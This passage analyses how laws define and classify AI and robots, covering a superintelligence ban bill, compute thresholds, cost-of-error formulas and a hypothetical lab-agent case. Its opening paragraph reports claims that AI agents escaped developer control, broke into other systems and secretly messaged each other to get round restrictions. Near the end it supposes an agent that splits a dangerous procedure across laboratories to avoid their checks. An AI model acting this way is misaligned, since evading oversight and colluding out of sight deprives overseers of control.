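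The sponsors could accept much of this, because they think current systems are already dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes incidents in which AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped its developers' control and broke into other companies' systems. In one case it describes, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged secret messages and worked together to get around their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also say the leading companies promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but have not taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill.

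There is also a good reason to ban precursors to superintelligence. If a superintelligent system could disempower humanity, a law that applied only once someone had built one would come too late. A law that applies earlier must rely on warning signs, which will sometimes be wrong. Yet individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

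Whether the bill is overinclusive depends on its purpose, as Fuller argued about the truck in the park. If the purpose is to stop companies from building anything like today's most advanced models, covering those models does not make it overinclusive. But the bill treats advanced AI differently from superintelligence. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a proxy for capability, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules, and then let approved companies continue. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs. If today's leading models already have a listed trait, the ban on precursors would also apply to them, and would continue after the pause ended. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to see how engineers could remove a model's ability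 to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming and mathematics.

Some people who want stricter regulation also object to the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He would still object even if the bill defined superintelligence perfectly.

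The bill has not become law, and it had poor prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress when introduced. In November 2026, Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A narrower bill might attract more votes, but Reason notes that the phrase appears only once in the existing bill, without a definition. The drafters would have to decide how much of the work a person can do before it no longer counts as self-improvement. For example, an engineer might use a model to suggest experiments, write the code and analyse the results for its successor, but still approve every step.

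## Ways to classify new systems without a settled definition

A legal definition of recursive self-improvement could be out of date before a court applied it, because AI companies keep changing how they divide research between people and models. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, suggest that robots and AI may have no right definition at all, since even a careful one can soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They recommend that laws regulate conduct rather than things wherever possible. Where a law must distinguish robots from everything else, they want courts to decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they recommend that regulators write it rather than legislators, and that it be short-lived.

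### Regulating conduct

Casey and Lemley's slogan is "regulate verbs, not nouns". For example, a city that wants to stop people from buying up concert tickets to resell them could forbid anyone to buy more than eight tickets to a show, whether by hand or with a program. If it banned ticket bots instead, it would have to define "bot".

Laws about things can also cover things that nobody had in mind. In the 1980s, the US Congress made it a crime to break into "federal interest computers". The statute's definition of "computer" excluded automated typewriters and pocket calculators, but not refrigerators. *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (Insurance Journal, 2019) gives refrigerators as an example of over-coverage. This does less harm than one might expect, because the law punishes only people who break in, and a burglar who hacks a refrigerator to find out whether a family is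 on holiday probably deserves punishment.

Verbs can be as hard to apply as nouns. American judges found this when they had to decide whether puppets perform and whether a salvage team possesses a wreck. Similarly, a rule against driving through red lights doesn't determine who was driving if a robotaxi runs one.

A conduct rule may also come too late. Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs before passengers board, rather than waiting to fine the manufacturer after a crash. To do this, they need a list of what requires approval, so they cannot avoid naming categories.

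The law sometimes has good reason to treat the same conduct differently when a machine does it. A police officer may stand on a corner and watch people walk past, but many people would object to a camera on every corner that recognised every face. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, calls the replacement of people by robots and AI the "substitution effect" and expects it to cause trouble in many areas of law. A rule against the cameras has to mention the machine, because a general ban on watching people in the street would be absurd.

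### Deciding case by case

Casey and Lemley propose that laws that must mention robots use Turing's Razor, which means identifying robots case by case. They name it after Alan Turing, the computer scientist who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how well they converse. Their six functional criteria are meant to guide these "I know it when I see it" judgements, which they think courts are generally better placed to make than legislators.

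Classifying a machine according to the purpose of a definition may work better than using a fixed list of essential features, because the features that seem essential can change. Balkin gives the example of the cell phone. In the 1980s, people might have said its essential feature was that it could make calls away from home, but by 2015 they used their phones mostly for other things. He argues that the features that matter depend on what a definition is for. A court deciding whether a machine is a robot under a particular law can consider that law's purpose, as Hart wanted judges to do with a rule banning vehicles from a park.

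However, a court can't decide a case from a list of criteria alone. If it treated the six criteria as yes-or-no questions, it would still have to choose how many a machine must meet, as with the four-of-six rule for games. Two courts could therefore use the same list and reach opposite results without either making a mistake.

A strong objection to leaving classification to the courts is that manufacturers need an answer before they sell anything. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) reports that healthcare robots often fall between the law on medical devices and the ISO standard for personal care robots. It argues that unclear categories make compliance harder and may make the machines less safe. A company that makes powered exoskeletons has to know which tests to run while it is still designing them, so a court ruling five years later, after someone has been hurt,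 would be little help. Rulings make the law clearer over time, but only for the kinds of machine that people sue over.

A written definition does not guarantee certainty either. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch noticed that the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left medicine out of its list of high-risk uses, and concluded that the duties for high-risk systems would not apply there. But the proposal also made AI high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed outside certification under other EU laws, including the one on medical devices. A small manufacturer could overlook this rule, as these two specialists did.

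### Definitions that expire

The case for short-lived definitions is that technical ones age quickly. According to Stanford Law School's *Mark Lemley Proposes We Embrace The Ineffable Nature of AI*, a definition that perfectly captured today's AI would probably be useless after the next advance. Weitzel gives the example of image generators, which commonly used generative adversarial networks in 2018. A law on abusive images that defined AI by that method would have missed diffusion models, which had become the most common method by 2024.

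Regulators can usually change a definition faster than legislators can, and an expiry date forces them to review it. But a company may need three years to design a robot, and a definition that expires after two could change before the robot is ready. Regulators can reduce this problem by applying each new definition only to machines whose design begins after a certain date. Older machines then stay under older definitions, so an inspector might have to apply three definitions in the same factory.

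A definition that expires without a replacement leaves a gap, and companies that benefit from it have a reason to delay the new definition. If an agency updates the definition, voters have less control than if a legislature does, which matters when a change in wording decides who can go to prison. Weitzel doubts that even a regulator with full powers could keep up, since by his figures the cost of training a leading model fell by more than 90% between January 2024 and January 2025.

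### Rules and standards

Casey and Lemley prefer standards to definitions, but the choice depends partly on how often a question will arise. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when officials work out what the law requires. With a rule, they do this before people act, and with a standard, afterwards, in each case that reaches them.

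A rule is therefore expensive to write and cheap to apply, and a standard is the reverse. Suppose that writing a rule costs F, and that each dispute costs r to settle under the rule and s under a standard. Over n disputes, the rule costs F + nr and the standard costs ns, so the rule is cheaper if

n > F / (s − r)

For example, an agency might spend $2 million on research to set a minimum distance between warehouse robots and workers. If each dispute costs $10,000 to settle under the rule and $50,000 under a standard of reasonable care, the rule becomes cheaper after 50 disputes. With 20 disputes a year, that takes two and a half years. But if better sensors make the minimum distance pointless after two years, the rule will have cost $2.4 million over 40 disputes, including the research, compared with $2 million for the standard.

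This supports Casey and Lemley's approach for machines that are rare, varied or likely to change soon, but counts against it for common machines that change slowly, such as factory arms. Most people who need to know the law never go to court, and their legal costs also count. If 5,000 warehouses each have to pay a lawyer to explain what "reasonable care" means, a rule may save more in legal fees in its first month than it cost to write.

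A complicated rule can lose much of its advantage. Weitzel points out that the AI Act's list of high-risk products includes marine equipment, which EU law defines by reference to international maritime conventions. The list is precise, but a small software company might have to hire a maritime lawyer to find out whether the list applies to it.

### The cost of each mistake

Both rules and standards will misclassify some systems, so Weitzel recommends choosing which kind of mistake to risk. He prefers an overly broad definition for autonomous weapons, because the greatest danger is that developers will design weapons that escape it. He prefers an overly narrow one for telemarketing, because a few extra sales calls do less harm than adding thousands of dollars to the costs of every company that makes a mobile app.

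One can make this advice exact. Let p be the probability that a doubtful system poses the risk that the law targets. Let a be the cost of wrongly including a harmless system, such as needless inspections, and let b be the cost of wrongly leaving out a dangerous one. If the law includes the system, it makes a mistake only if the system is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)a. If the law leaves the system out, the expected cost is pb. Including it is better when

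(1 − p)a < pb

Adding pa to both sides gives a < p(a + b), and therefore

p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly including a system does 1 unit of harm and wrongly omitting one does 9, the law should include any system with more than a 10% chance of posing the risk. For example, if 100 of 1,000 similar systems are dangerous, including them all wrongly burdens 900 harmless systems, which does 900 units of harm. Omitting them all misses 100 dangerous systems, which also does 900 units of harm (100 × 9), so 10% is the break-even point.

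| Cost of wrongful inclusion | Cost of wrongful omission | Include if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |

Telemarketing might belong near the top of this table and autonomous weapons near the bottom. The rule replaces the disguised query of whether a system is really a robot or AI with a question about risk.

The same figures can show when to test a system before classifying it. Suppose a system has a 20% probability of belonging in the category, wrongly including it costs 1, and wrongly leaving it out costs 9. Including it then has an expected cost of 0.8, and leaving it out has an expected cost of 1.8. A test that always gave the right answer would avoid the 0.8 expected cost of including the system, so it would be worth up to 0.8.

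The rule's main weakness is that someone has to estimate its inputs. A manufacturer and a safety campaigner are likely to disagree about all three numbers, and for a new technology there may be little evidence to settle the disagreement. The costs can also change in response to the law. If a company can escape a duty by trivially changing its product, each omission encourages others, so b is higher than the harm from a single system. But people who disagree about a probability or a cost at least know what evidence would help, which is often not true of people who disagree about the word "robot".

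### Training compute as a proxy

Regulators cannot easily measure how dangerous an AI model is, so some laws use a proxy threshold. The usual one is training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

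The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model would face the extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, about eight times this model's total.

Weitzel sees several advantages in such thresholds. They give developers a clear line. They also apply to a model, which is a definite set of numbers, rather than to a "system", whose boundaries are hard to identify. And developers can estimate the total before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists.

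However, the number of operations used in training does not directly measure what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, for instance, reached new levels of performance mainly by computing more after a user had asked a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 outperformed several leading models of its time. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. V3 would have fallen below that minimum, since Weitzel puts its training cost at about $5.5 million.

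### How a compute threshold wears out

Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous ability requires 10²⁶ operations today, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the ability requires

10²⁶ / gᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, developers will be able to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with only 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years, since 3^2.1 is about 10. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, that will take about 1.3 years. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ would miss a larger number of dangerous models each year, even if nobody tried to avoid it.

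The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 already misses some leading models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes later stages of training, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. backslashN thinks this is bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters, since smaller ones might be enough to train dangerous models. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, so SB 53 may still cover the most capable Claude models.

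According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, said that the company had called a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though Anthropic cannot check the comparison because its competitors keep their figures secret.

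Legislators have tried to plan for such changes. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and add other indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. This is slower than the European method, but it leaves the decision with elected politicians.

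A legislature could instead require the threshold to be divided each year by the measured gain in efficiency. This would be difficult because the gain can depend on the size of the model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each token. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A regulator who relied on the smaller run would lower a threshold of 10²⁵ to about 9 × 10²⁴, while one who relied on the larger run would lower it to about 2.5 × 10²⁴. A model that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations would be below the first threshold but above the second.

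Lowering a threshold also draws objections. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, began to circulate in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Computing gets cheaper, so small companies will probably be able to afford 10²⁵ operations one day. Whether the bill would then be overinclusive depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to supervise whichever companies are furthest ahead should rise as they advance, but one meant to prevent a certain kind of harm should fall as algorithms improve, because a start-up's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

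In the second case, if missing a risky model is nine times as bad as regulating a safe one, the cost rule suggests that regulators should lower the line until models just above it have about a 10% chance of posing the risk. That point moves down as better algorithms make models of a given size more capable.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill used compute to select models for supervision and a separate test of harm to decide which could be blocked. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It is sensible to use an easily measured proxy to choose which models to examine and a more demanding test to ban them, because wrongly banning a model does much more harm than wrongly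 examining one. But requiring the risk to be imminent may make the test too demanding, since a model could clearly be able to help someone build a weapon before anybody had planned an attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

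Regulators could also use pretraining loss as a proxy, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 in 4 has a loss of 2 bits. Better algorithms reduce the loss even when compute stays the same, so a loss limit should stay useful for longer than a compute limit. However, Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

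Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring companies instead of individual models. Its three measurements are how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These could reveal a dangerous acceleration that no single training run would show, but regulators would need access to a company's internal records to verify the measurements.

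### A software agent that directs laboratory robots

As a hypothetical example, a software company sells an AI agent that designs chemistry experiments. The agent runs on a language model that another company trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A paint manufacturer tells the agent to find a tougher coating. The agent sends instructions over the internet to a commercial laboratory, where robotic arms mix the chemicals. The laboratory returns the results, and the agent chooses the next experiment. One mixture it orders gives off a toxic gas that injures a technician.

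**Defining the robot.** Under ISO's definition, the arms may be robots, but the agent is not, because it is only software. A safety law for robots would apply to the laboratory's equipment but not to the agent, which chose the mixture. The agent and the arms are hard to treat as a single robot because they have different owners and the agent could switch to another laboratory. The EU's definition of an AI system clearly covers the agent, but it is unclear whether the laboratory's control software belongs to the same system. Weitzel argues that the word "designed" in that definition does not help, because developers design such programs to connect with other people's. The difficulty fits Balkin's view that robots and AI agents lie on a continuum and should not be distinguished too sharply.

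**Regulating conduct.** A law could forbid laboratories to mix listed combinations of chemicals without a safety check. It would apply whether a person or an agent placed the order, so nobody would need to classify the agent. But it would not have prevented the accident if the list omitted the mixture. A broader ban on ordering dangerous experiments would cover the mixture, but a court would have to decide whether the paint manufacturer, the software company or the agent had ordered the experiment.

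**Deciding case by case.** After the accident, a court could ask who was able to predict or stop the experiment, and treat the agent as part of a robot if that served the purpose of the safety law. Another court might decide that the same agent was not a robot under an insurance policy, and both decisions could be sensible. But both would come too late to help the laboratory decide whether to keep its technicians out of the room. Balkin adds that blame is hard to assign when no one could have foreseen the particular injury. Holding companies liable without fault would solve that problem, but he warns that it could discourage innovation and may not suit criminal law.

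**A short-lived definition.** For the next two years, a regulator could define an "autonomous experimenter" as software that starts physical experiments without a person approving each one. This definition is clear and covers the agent, but the software company could escape it by adding an "approve" button that a tired employee might press 300 times a day without reading the requests. The regulator could not close that gap until the next version of the definition.

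A laboratory that receives thousands of orders a day needs a rule that a computer can apply, such as a list of forbidden combinations. A standard of reasonable care would suit unusual experiments better, because nobody can list them all in advance. The laboratory could use both and send any order with an unfamiliar combination to a chemist.

The language model's training compute is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Both laws place their duties on the company that trained the model, which may not know that anyone has connected it to a laboratory. That connection makes the agent much more dangerous but doesn't change the model's training compute. If the software company switched to a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the new model would fall below both thresholds, but the agent could still order the same mixture.

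**Weighing the two errors.** Suppose experts estimate a 3% chance that the agent will cause a serious accident. If wrongly omitting the agent is 9 times as bad as wrongly including it, the law should include it only when the chance is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so it should leave this agent out. If a serious accident could kill many people and wrongful omission is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and the law should include the agent. Now suppose the laboratory starts checking orders and stops nine out of ten dangerous ones. The chance of an accident falls to 0.3%, and the law should leave the agent out even at the 1% threshold, although nobody has changed the agent.

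| Method | Does it cover the agent? | Who has duties? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's definition of a robot | No, only the arms | The laboratory |
| Ban on mixing listed chemicals unchecked | It does not need to | The laboratory |
| Case by case | Unknown until a court decides | Whoever the court holds responsible |
| Two-year definition | Yes, until someone adds an "approve" button | The software company |
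| EU compute threshold | Only its language model | The model's developer |
| California compute threshold | No | Nobody |
| Cost rule, costs of 1 and 9 | No | The rule does not determine this |
| Cost rule, costs of 1 and 99 | Yes, unless the laboratory checks orders | The rule does not determine this |

Some of these disagreements are harmless, because the methods put duties on different companies and a legislature can use several at once. For example, it can ban mixing listed chemicals and also put a duty on the software company. The two compute thresholds, however, conflict in practice, since the same model counts as risky enough for extra duties in Europe but not in California.

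The choice of method would matter if the agent divided a dangerous procedure into three steps and sent each to a different laboratory. Each laboratory would check its own order and find nothing wrong, so a rule that applied only to laboratories would fail even if they all obeyed it. Only the paint manufacturer and the software company could see all three orders. Of the methods in the table, only the two-year definition clearly gives either of them a duty before anyone is hurt.
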